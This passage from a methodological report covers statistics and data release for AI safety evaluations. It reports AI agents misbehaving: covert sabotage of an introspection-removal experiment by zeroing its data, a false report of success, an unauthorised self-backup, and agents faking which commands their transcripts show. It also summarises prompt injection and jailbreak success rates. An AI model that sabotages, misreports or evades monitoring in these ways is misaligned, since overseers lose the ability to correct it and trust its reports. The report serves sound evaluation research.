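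"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs of all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is more precise than the median. In a case study with 100 runs of each algorithm, the median was still quite uncertain after 50 runs, while the interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals.

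Trimming extreme scores suits a ranking of methods, because an outlier score on one game is poor evidence about the next game. But in a safety test, the extremes may be the main finding. The interquartile mean of the per-item rates is 10% for the spread model and 0% for the concentrated one, because the concentrated model's 16 failing items all fall in the discarded quarter. Using the interquartile mean on single verdicts is worse, since any model with an unsafe rate below 25% would score 0%.

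Another of their measures, the optimality gap, adapts better. It averages how far each score falls short of a target and gives no credit for exceeding it. For a safety tester who tolerates an unsafe rate of up to 5% on any item, the equivalent measure is the average excess over 5%, which is 6.3 percentage points for the spread model and 9.2 for the concentrated one.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each threshold (one minus the cumulative distribution). They build the profile from individual runs because a profile of each task's average over a few runs is biased. This works for a safety test graded from 0 to 10, but when verdicts are only safe or unsafe, a profile of runs is a flat line at the mean. The tester then has to use per-item rates and account for the bias.

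### The chance that every run is safe

An agent that handles the same kind of task every day needs to get it right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. The safety equivalent of pass^k is the chance that all k runs of an item are safe, which is (1 − x)ᵏ for an item with unsafe rate x. The tester averages this over the items.

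Comparing these measures with the mean shows how evenly failures are spread across tasks. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of runs. It succeeded at least once in three runs on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%. If every task had the same success rate, those figures would be 98.2% and 40.2%. If every task always succeeded or always failed, both would be 73.8%. Kimi-K3's actual figures fall between these two cases, with mixed results on 29% of tasks.

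If each run has a 1% chance of an unsafe response, the chance of at least one in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But a tester who knows only that the average is 1% can't assume this figure holds in every situation. The table shows the chance of at least one unsafe response when a 1% average is spread over 100 items in different ways.

| Unsafe rates | One random item, run 100 times | All 100 items, run once each |
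|---|---|---|
| 1% on every item | 63% | 63% |
| 10% on ten items, 0% on the rest | 10% | 65% |
| 50% on two items, 0% on the rest | 2% | 75% |
| 100% on one item, 0% on the rest | 1% | 100% |

In every cell, the expected number of unsafe responses is one. As with the blind-spot model, concentration makes repeating one request much less likely to produce an unsafe response, but it makes a pass through the whole list somewhat more likely to produce at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of at least one unsafe response across the list aggregate risk. If the 100 requests were random draws from a very large population with the same mix of rates, that probability would be 63% in every row.

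Anthropic reports success rates by attempt and by scenario for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra detectors, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 27 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had the same 2.68% chance of success, practically all 40 scenarios would have had at least one. A filter passed more than half of the requests to an older model, which may explain some of the unevenness. In a similar test with 14 computer-use scenarios, all five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, while the two successes against Claude Fable 5.1 came from different scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks worse than Fable 5.1 by attempts but better by scenarios, although Anthropic considers the difference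 noise.

In another test, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported only the average refusal rate, which was 90.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The about 59 runs without a refusal could have come from six requests that the model almost never refuses, or from nearly all 61 requests, with the model failing to refuse each one once.

Rankings of jailbreak methods can change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared methods on one model and found that one had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting failure rates for several numbers of attempts. It leaves open whether all the extra failures from repeated runs are real, because some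 may be incoherent responses that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Even a low error rate matters over many runs, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses to the same item.

### Why raw quantiles exaggerate the spread

So far we have assumed that the tester knows the true rates. In practice the tester has a few runs per item, and chance makes the observed rates vary more than the true ones. Suppose every item has a true unsafe rate of 20% and the tester runs each one five times. About 33% of the items will have no unsafe responses (0.8⁵), and about 6% will have three or more. A third of the items will look perfectly safe and a small group will look as if they usually fail, though all the items have the same true rate.

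| Runs per item | Observed 90th percentile | Observed mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 53% |
| 20 | 30% | 37% |
| 100 | 25% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 20% |

Adding items does not help, because with thousands of items and five runs each, the 90th percentile would settle at 40%. The lower end of the curve is wrong too. If every item had a true rate of 5%, about 77% of items would have no unsafe responses in five runs, so the observed median would be 0%.

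This bias matters most for comparisons. The same model will seem to do worse on its worst items when tested with five runs per item than with 20, so a table should never mix results from different run counts without a correction.

### Fitting a distribution of true rates

The correction estimates the distribution of true rates that, with chance added, would best explain the observed counts. A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). When both parameters are large, the items have similar rates. When both are below 1, most items are close to 0% or 100%. The chance that an item has y unsafe responses in m runs is then

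P(y) = C(m, y) × B(α + y, β + m − y) / B(α, β)

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y runs from m, and B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. Software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Feng and colleagues warn against the shortcut of fitting the curve directly to the observed rates, which treats them as free of noise and can go wrong with few runs.

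In an invented example, a tester runs 126 items five times each, and 20% of the responses are unsafe.

| Unsafe runs (of 5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items observed | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Items expected if every rate were 20% | 41 | 52 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The counts vary more than chance alone would explain, so the items' true rates differ. The best-fitting beta distribution has α = 1 and β = 4, and under it the share of items with a true rate above t is (1 − t)⁴. The tester can compare the raw and fitted summaries.

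| Summary | Raw | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 16% |
| 90th percentile | 60% | 44% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 70% | 55% |
| Chance that ten runs of an item are all safe | 48% | 29% |

The raw figures overstate the danger of the worst items, but the one in the last row understates the danger because it treats the 56 items without a failure as perfectly safe. Many of them would eventually fail.

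Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this kind of correction on existing data from 104 model-benchmark pairs. The benchmarks were mostly mathematics competitions with 30 to 53 problems, plus a set of 3,600 graduate-level science questions. Each problem had 80 recorded runs. They gave each method only the first few runs, in random order, and compared its estimates with those from all 80. Their own method fits a mixture of one to four beta curves, with the number chosen by a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

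They used five runs per problem to estimate two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60. The table gives the average error over both measures.

| Data | Raw rates (points) | Beta mixture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First group of competitions | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Second group of competitions | 14.8 | 6.6 |
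| Science questions | 13.7 | 1.4 |

To bring the error within 3 points, the mixture needed a median of 15 runs per problem and the raw rates needed 35.

The mixture is unnecessary when the tester has at least k runs of each item. The tester can instead use a direct formula, which gives the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run is safe. For an item with eight safe runs out of ten and k = 3, that share is 56 of 120 sets, or 47%, while the raw calculation, 0.8³, gives 51%. The direct formula is unbiased, and Tironi and colleagues found it the most accurate of the three methods in this range.

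Their evidence supports using the correction for repeated attempts better than using it for quantiles over items. They checked fitted quantiles only across prompt templates, and none of their data concern safety. Feng and colleagues used harmful requests, but their result also concerns repeated attempts. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

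The beta curve may also fit a safety test's results badly. Tironi and colleagues' criterion selected a single beta curve in 95% of their fits, but such a curve can't have one clump of items at exactly 0% and another at 30%. Five runs per item also reveal little about such a shape, because quite different curves predict the same counts. In the example with 126 items, the fitted chance that all k runs of an item are safe is 4 / (4 + k), which falls to 0.4% at k = 1,000. If the model never failed on a tenth of the items, the true chance would be at least 10%. The tester should therefore check whether the fitted curve reproduces the observed counts, and give the most suspicious items more runs before relying on the tails.

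### An interval around a percentile

A percentile needs an interval as much as a mean does, and a simple way to get one is to use ranks. If a tester draws 200 independent items, the number above the true 90th percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so it will be between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. The interval therefore runs from the rate of the 29th-worst item to that of the 12th-worst.

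A 99th percentile from 200 items means little for the same reason. On average only two items lie above it, so replacing one of them could move it a long way. There is also a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 items is above the true 99th percentile, and even the worst observed rate would then be too low. The tester needs at least 368 items to use the worst one's rate as the upper end of a 95% interval. If the 200 prompts are 40 scenarios in five wordings each, the two worst prompts may well be wordings of the same scenario.

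The rank method gives an interval for the quantile of the observed rates, which include noise. For a quantile corrected for that noise, the tester can bootstrap whole items (or whole scenarios) and refit the beta curve in each round. Agarwal and colleagues instead resample the runs within each task and keep the tasks fixed, so their intervals describe uncertainty about that benchmark only. Tironi and colleagues calculate their intervals from how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters change. With five runs per problem, their intervals for 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide on a 30-problem competition. For one model on the 3,600 science questions, the intervals averaged less than 3 points wide across a range of attempt counts.

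For a model with millions of users, even the 99th percentile is not extreme enough. Jones and colleagues try to use a test of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest unsafe rate among tens of thousands. They mostly avoid sampling noise by calculating the probability of a specific harmful output, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's word probabilities. They convert each request's probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests above each one. They extend the line to estimate the rate for the worst request in 10,000 or 90,000.

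In tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual highest rate 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and because the line depends on only ten requests, another test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

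## What should be released for each item, and what held back?

Clustered standard errors, paired tests, per-item plots and quantiles all use the same file, with one row per run. A team that saves only its averages can't produce any of them later, and nobody outside the team can produce them unless it releases the file. The table lists the fields the file needs.

| Field | What fails without it |
|---|---|
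| Item identifier | Paired differences, flip rates and per-item rates |
| Cluster identifier, such as the scenario | Clustered standard errors |
| Condition and model version | Any before-and-after comparison |
| Template | Ranges over templates |
| Exact input, including the system prompt | Reruns and the search for faulty items |
| Run number and seed | Exact reruns, and the split between variance within items and between them |
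| Settings, such as temperature, length limit, tools and computing limits | Comparisons with other reports |
| Response, or the whole transcript for an agent | Scoring by a second judge or a person |
| Verdict and the judge's full reply | Recalculating the score and finding errors in how a program read the reply |
| Judge, its version and its instructions | Telling a change in the model from a change in the judge |
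| Completion status | Telling a safe response from a crash or an empty reply |
| Tokens, time and cost | Planning the size of the next test |

In the invented team's file, the third wording of scenario 17 might have this row for its run after training:

```
item_id:       s17-w3
cluster_id:    s17
condition:     after training
model:         team-model, checkpoint 1200
template:      t1
input:         "Write a text that looks like it's from a bank
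                and gets people to send their PIN."
run, seed:     1, 20481
settings:      temperature 0.7, limit 1,024 tokens, no tools
response:      "I can't write that, but I can explain how to
                spot messages like it."
status:        completed
verdict:       safe
judge_reply:   "SAFE. The response declines and offers advice."
judge:         judge-model-2026-08, instructions v4
cost:          212 input and 24 output tokens, $0.001
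```

The file for both rounds has 400 such rows. Readers can compute the flip rate, the clustered interval and McNemar's test from the item, cluster, condition and verdict alone. The other fields are for people who doubt the verdicts or want to extend the experiment.

### Why the response matters as well as the verdict

Readers can correct a wrong verdict only if the responses are released. In the first set of results from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models abandon their answers when a user disagrees, the judge appeared to have given 190 verdicts of "correct", ten of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". This implied that a very small model had at first answered every trivia question correctly, but the researchers had read wrong answers themselves. The program that read the judge's replies was searching for the word CORRECT, which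 is also part of INCORRECT, so it recorded "incorrect" verdicts as "correct".

The researchers had stored the responses, so they could correct the verdicts without running the models again. Generating the responses took hours, while judging them again took a few minutes and about 1,000 calls per model. A tester who has also stored the judge's replies can correct an error like this one without calling the judge again.

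Stored responses also let a person check the judge, which isn't possible from its verdicts alone. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tests agents that remember earlier tasks, a person reviewed the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses. The judge caught at least 95% of the cases the person considered unsafe, but only 50% to 69% of the cases it flagged were unsafe. With such a judge, a measured unsafe rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of roughly 10% to 15%.

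### From a recommendation to a common format

Researchers called for item-level results before most safety tests of language models existed. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) asked researchers to publish every recorded result for every system on every item, along with the items' labels. One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

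Burnell and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They attribute this partly to a lack of credit for the extra work and to researchers' fears that others would find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up results first. Their suggested remedies include citable identifiers for sets of results and funding that depends on release. Three years after their paper, none of the 16 sources in Singh's audit of compressed models had released item-level results for the tasks behind their claims.

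Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, arguing that release should be the default "whenever legally and ethically feasible", so that testers would have to justify withholding data. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

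Pooling results from many testers also requires a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a schema (a fixed list of fields with rules for filling them in) and a public repository for the results. The repository's results cover 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks and came in 31 formats. Each evaluation must have a summary, but a file of per-item records is optional. In the summaries, testers usually leave out details of how the model was run. When each format counts equally, only 23% of entries give the temperature and 27% name the service that ran the model.

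The per-item schema has fields for most of what the table above lists, but none for clusters. A safety tester would have to put the scenario in the general metadata field and explain it there. A useful addition is a code calculated from the text of the item and its reference answer. Testers can use it to match items they numbered differently, and to detect when someone has edited an item but kept its old identifier. If a record contains a mistake, the contributor adds a corrected one and marks the original as superseded, so earlier analyses remain reproducible.

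### What the data has revealed

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the open model LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the company traced the gap to the evaluation software. It compared three programs that used the same questions but slightly different prompts and different rules for a correct answer.

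| Program | When an answer counts as correct | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The right letter is the most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | The right letter is what the model actually writes | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's Harness (early 2023) | The right letter with its full answer text is the most probable of the four | 48.8% | 52.7% |

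The choice of program changed LLaMA's score by 15 points and reversed its ranking against Falcon. The Harness's maintainers later changed it to match the original code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) responded to the wider problem by publishing every prompt and prediction behind its scores.

Even with the same software, results can differ for reasons that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. For one benchmark, the two sets had no items in common, because a change in the order of the source data led the program to select different examples. For another, one model's official responses were all empty and had scored zero, while its new ones contained text. A safety test might well count an empty response as safe.

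Item-level data can also show that a test measures something other than its stated subject. One task in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, is meant to measure deduction. An item might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. The groups split largely by answer word, which should make no difference if only deduction mattered. One group consisted entirely of items with the answer "sheep", another almost entirely of "wolf", and the third almost entirely of "mouse" and "cat". The score therefore depends partly on which animals a model tends to name.

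*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern in BIG-Bench Hard, using the leaderboard's public results for 1,348 models on 5,761 items. On 250 questions about humorous changes to names, two versions of a Mistral model got 109 and 113 right, but one did about 30 points better than the other when the correct option was A and about 35 points worse when it was C. In a separate experiment with 18 models, this kind of grouping was stronger when scoring used only the option's letter than when it used the option's text, so the scoring method is at least partly responsible.

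Two models in the main data differed by only 14 correct answers, but they moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings when Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of favouring certain answers. A safety test that asks models whether a request is harmful could have the same weakness. A model that tends to say yes could tie with one that tends to say no, although the first raises false alarms and the second misses real harm.

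Pooled results can also help find faulty items. For each MMLU item, Jiang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. It was 0.84 for one item but close to zero or negative for others, which can be a sign of ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. In a safety test, an item that the otherwise safest models keep failing may be faulty too. This check needs results from many models, which a single team seldom has.

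### Transcripts from safety tests

For agents, the response is a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its tests because success rates show how often agents fail but not why. An agent that fails a hacking task may have been unable to do it or may have refused, and these mean very different things for safety.

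In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and published all 240 transcripts in an online viewer. A GPT-5.5 judge sorted the runs by outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in eight. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did.

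The transcripts show that the label "covert sabotage" covers very different acts. In one run, Gemini replaced the data that the experiment needed with zeros, so training ran normally but had no effect. It then reported success and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi's one covert act was making an unauthorised backup copy. Each counts as one run in the chart, but a reader who considers the backup much less serious can find it in the transcripts and reclassify it.

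Readers can also regroup the runs by whether Gemini said it might be in a test, which it did in 12 of 20. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about half the time, so the runs give no real evidence that suspecting a test made sabotage more likely.

Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for bad behaviour, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario that would trigger bad behaviour in that model. This is the evaluation's main limitation, and more transcripts of the same scenario would not fix it. Even within this scenario, finding no covert sabotage in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%.

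Transcripts are not always reliable. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with outside investigators. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reports that the agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all minor. Agents should therefore be unable to tamper with the software that records their runs.

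### Reasons to hold data back

If test items leak into training data, a model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer on others. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy makes leakage harder to detect. A developer can filter out test items only if it knows what they are, and outsiders need item-level results to look for signs of leakage. This argument is convincing for prompts that are already public, such as the AdvBench and HarmBench requests in Larsen's experiment, because publishing a model's responses to them exposes no new items. It is less convincing for a new private test, whose items, once published, would stay out of training data only if every developer filtered carefully. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed safeguards still need testing in practice.

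Responses may contain hazardous content, a more serious problem for safety tests than for general benchmarks. A public file should not include working instructions for a nerve agent, even if they would be useful for checking the judge. But usually only some rows are dangerous. In the invented team's second round, the judge rated 172 of the 200 responses safe, and the team could publish those in full after checking them for missed harm.

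Verdicts can be sensitive too, because attackers can use a list of the prompts that worked. If the model is already available and the prompts are ordinary requests, the list saves an attacker little effort, since anyone can try 200 prompts. The list helps attackers more if the prompts are new jailbreaks or if each attempt is an expensive agent task.

Some transcripts contain private or licensed material. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy will sometimes prevent release, but point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite considerable privacy problems. Testers can avoid most of these problems by inventing their scenarios, as Lynch and colleagues did, but a model may notice that a scenario is invented and behave differently.

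Preparing the data also takes work. Jiang and colleagues note that the responses already exist when an evaluation ends, so they only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three common evaluation programs, including Inspect AI, which the UK institute developed. They estimate that rerunning all the evaluations in their repository would cost about $221,000 to $368,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every benchmark has 1,000 short questions, but it gives some idea of what sharing could save. Storing and maintaining the shared data would still need long-term funding.

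The chance that outsiders will find flaws in a safety claim is one of the best reasons to publish the data behind it. Fear of this may explain why researchers withhold data, but it hardly justifies doing so.

### Partial release

A tester who can't publish everything has several other options.

| Form of release | What outsiders can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, identifiers and topic labels without text | Clustered errors, paired tests, flip rates and quantiles | They can't tell whether the verdicts are right |
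| Selected excerpts | How the judge treated those cases | The cases may not be typical |
| Encrypted files | Everything, if they have the key | Someone with the key can pass the text on |
| Embargo | Everything, after a delay | The data may arrive after the decisions it could have informed |
| Vetted access | Whatever the agreement covers | Everyone else has to trust the investigators |
| Held-out items | Everything about the public items | They can't inspect the withheld ones |

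Verdicts are useful even without the text. Luo and colleagues needed little more for their main analysis than a grid of 7.8 million right-or-wrong marks, the task names and the correct answers. A safety tester could release a similar grid with scenario and topic labels, from which outsiders could calculate almost every statistic that does not require a new judge.

Excerpts partly fill the gap. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) prints short, cleaned-up extracts from responses beside an expert's labels and the judge's. In one, a model correctly summarised a web page that contained an instruction to output the word "BLUE". The expert called this a success, but the judge gave it only partial credit. Hand-picked examples like this show what kinds of mistakes a judge makes, but a random sample would also show how often it makes them. If the judge is wrong on five of 50 randomly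 chosen rows, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate is 4% to 21%.

Encryption keeps web crawlers from collecting readable transcripts as training data. The blogger 152334h describes its use in Anthropic's SLEIGHT-Bench, which tests programs that monitor agents for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic encrypted the transcripts because training on them could make a misaligned model more capable. Its publications about the test also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the pages and remove them from training data. Neither measure stops people from describing the contents in their own words elsewhere.

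Jiang and colleagues suggest that an embargo last for a period announced in advance, such as one evaluation cycle. In a safety test, the developer could use that time to fix the failures before the prompts become public.

Vetted outsiders can be given access to material that is too sensitive to publish. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gave METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

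Holding back some items can help detect leaks. The tester splits the items at random, publishes one part and keeps the other for later tests. If a new model does much better on the public part, it may have been trained on those items. But the two parts contain different items, so the comparison can't use pairing. With 100 independent items in each part and unsafe rates of 5% on the public part and 12% on the held-out part, the 95% interval for the 7-point gap runs from about −1 to +15 points, so only a large leak would be obvious in a test of that size.

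NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, withholds all of its test items. Organisations supply data that nobody else can see, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests. The first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics and video events, not safety. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It plans to publish the name of the dataset, along with the task, model, metric, scores and uncertainty.

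This gives strong protection against leaks, and developers can compare their models on equal terms. But outsiders can't recalculate the uncertainty with different clusters, look for faulty items, or discover a pattern like the one in bAbI. NIST could reduce this drawback by publishing each model's item-level scores under random identifiers, which would allow paired comparisons without revealing the items.

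## What does current guidance ask for, and what do safety reports contain?

In 2026, government institutes and researchers published several guides to testing language models. The guides broadly agree that testers should report a measure of uncertainty with each score and run each item more than once. They offer much less advice on handling items that are related to each other. Most cover tests of what a model can do, so they only partly apply to safety experiments.

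### Who has to follow the guidance

Nearly all current guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released a public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on tests scored by a program or another model. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST accepted comments until March 31.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, wrote its guide, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators. AISI announced it in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide has no legal force. It builds on the NIST draft and still links to the January version of that draft, so NIST had probably not finished a final version by July.

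The closest thing to a binding rule is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity means the result is correct for the conditions tested, and external validity means it carries over to real use. Developers choose whether to sign the Code, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Testing several prompt templates is relevant to external validity, and keeping settings and per-item records is relevant to reproducibility.

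### Written for capability tests

The International Network's guide excludes most kinds of safety experiment. It doesn't cover attempts to get around a model's safeguards, for which it gives refusal tests as an example, propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives its users. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Larsen's repeated harmful requests, Anthropic's prompt injection tests and the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues would fall outside its scope. Interpreting results, which includes deciding whether a six-point fall in the unsafe rate is real, would also fall outside it.

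The NIST draft is also mainly about capability, although NIST says many of its practices apply to other properties, such as robustness. In November 2026 the agency released a separate draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until February 22. ("SI" apparently stands for super intelligence.)

Some advice written for capability tests is also useful for safety tests. The International Network tells evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test, but says the number of items in each set matters more than the percentages. A safety team that compares ten system prompts needs the same separation. Otherwise it will tend to choose a prompt that did well on those items partly by chance, and report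 a score that overstates how well the prompt works.

Separating the tuning prompts from the final test prompts makes the final estimate less precise. If the invented team kept a quarter of its 200 prompts for the final test, the ordinary standard error of a 14% unsafe rate would rise from 2.5 to 4.9 points. The team would also have to split the prompts by scenario. If three wordings of a scenario were in the tuning set and two in the final set, the final test would partly repeat the tuning.

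### The practices compared

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a minimum reporting standard for models that write software. The table compares this standard with the International Network's guide and with the parts of the NIST draft that Princeton University quotes or describes in its comment.

| Practice | NIST draft | International Network | Ortin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Analysis that allows for random responses and the choice of items | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent) | A confidence interval for each main result, with its level stated |
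| Clustering | The choice of items counts as a source of variation | Varied items, but no adjustment for related ones | None |
| Pairing | Comparable test protocols | The same scoring rules and judges for every model | Paired tests and intervals when items are shared |
| Runs and seeds | Number of trials per item, weighed against cost | Several trials per item, with the number documented | Runs until the interval is narrow enough; the seed where available |
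| Templates | Sensitivity analyses | Templates recorded | Exact prompts recorded |
| Distributions | Worst-case behaviour, as an emerging practice | Worst-case statistics for risk assessment | Spread over runs, with a plot where possible |
| Per-item release | Item-level results as something to consider; transcripts as an emerging practice | Full logs kept, but not necessarily published | None |

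Clustering is the most serious gap. A tester could follow the International Network's guide or Ortin's standard in full and still treat five wordings of one scenario as five independent items. The invented team, with its 20% unsafe rate, would then report an interval of 14.5–25.5% instead of 10.4–29.6%.

Comparable conditions make a paired analysis possible, but the tester still has to do one. If two models answer the same prompts under the same judge and the report gives only an average and error bar for each, readers can't see which prompts had different outcomes, and they lose most of the precision gained by pairing.

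The advice on records is more thorough. The International Network considers summary statistics insufficient on their own and tells evaluators to keep the model's and the judge's logs, along with the model version, provider, code version and all settings. It also asks them to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. An evaluator who follows this advice has almost everything needed for the other practices, and could account for clustering and pairing later without rerunning the model.

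The guide's list of terms also describes preregistration as best practice, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. The preregistration would be the natural place to declare the margin for an equivalence test, which neither this guide nor Ortin's standard requires.

### What critics of the NIST draft wanted

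The NIST draft describes two sources of variation that add together: the randomness of the model's responses and the choice of items. (A separate NIST report covers the distinction between performance on a fixed test and on similar items.) The draft advises testers to consider publishing item-level results as well as averages. Researchers at Princeton University want testers to also report each task's variance over runs, which reflects the randomness of the responses. They object to treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They think repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent behaves consistently.

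Their other main request is to report the tail, meaning the worst outcomes and how severe the failures are. This differs from a 90th percentile of unsafe rates, which describes how often the worst items fail. Suppose two of the invented team's 40 unsafe responses before training were severe, and six of the 28 afterwards. The unsafe rate would fall from 20% to 14% while the number of severe responses tripled. The team should look at those six responses, but a split of two to six is weak evidence of a real increase. If each severe response were equally likely to occur in either round, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time.

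In the Princeton researchers' tests of customer service agents, a language model read each transcript. The model checked the agent's actions against rules, such as charging the correct amount and verifying the customer's identity, then quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model tested. The method needs full transcripts, so the researchers want NIST to present releasing transcripts as a condition for a meaningful safety evaluation, not just as an aid to reproducibility. But severity ratings from a model need the same checks as any other judge's verdicts.

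In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil society organisations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) ask for another breakdown of results, by legally protected group in areas such as housing and lending. They also want tests for disparate treatment, in which a model gives different answers to requests that are identical except for the person's group. Because these requests come in pairs, with one for each group, the tester can apply McNemar's test to the answers.

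NFHA based its advice partly on its own test of models that recommended homes to buyers. Staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a provider may withdraw the model used to judge responses. If the tester has kept the responses, a replacement judge can score both old and new ones, so a comparison over time doesn't mix two judges.

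### A reporting standard put into practice

Ortin's standard is the most specific of these documents and comes with a worked example. It lists nine kinds of information to report: quality, stability, uncertainty, sampling, model, settings, reproducibility, evaluation procedure and resources used. Quality is usually the mean, and stability is usually the standard deviation over repeated runs.

The tester chooses a target width for the confidence interval instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. After a minimum number of runs, the tester adds runs one at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Consistent systems therefore need fewer runs than erratic ones.

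This rule needs care in safety tests. Suppose a tester repeats a prompt until its 95% Wilson interval is at most 10 points wide. A prompt that never gets an unsafe response would need 35 runs, and one that gets them half the time would need 381. But the interval for the first prompt would run from 0% to about 10%, which is too imprecise for a dangerous request. For rare harms, a target for the interval's upper limit makes more sense than a target for its width.

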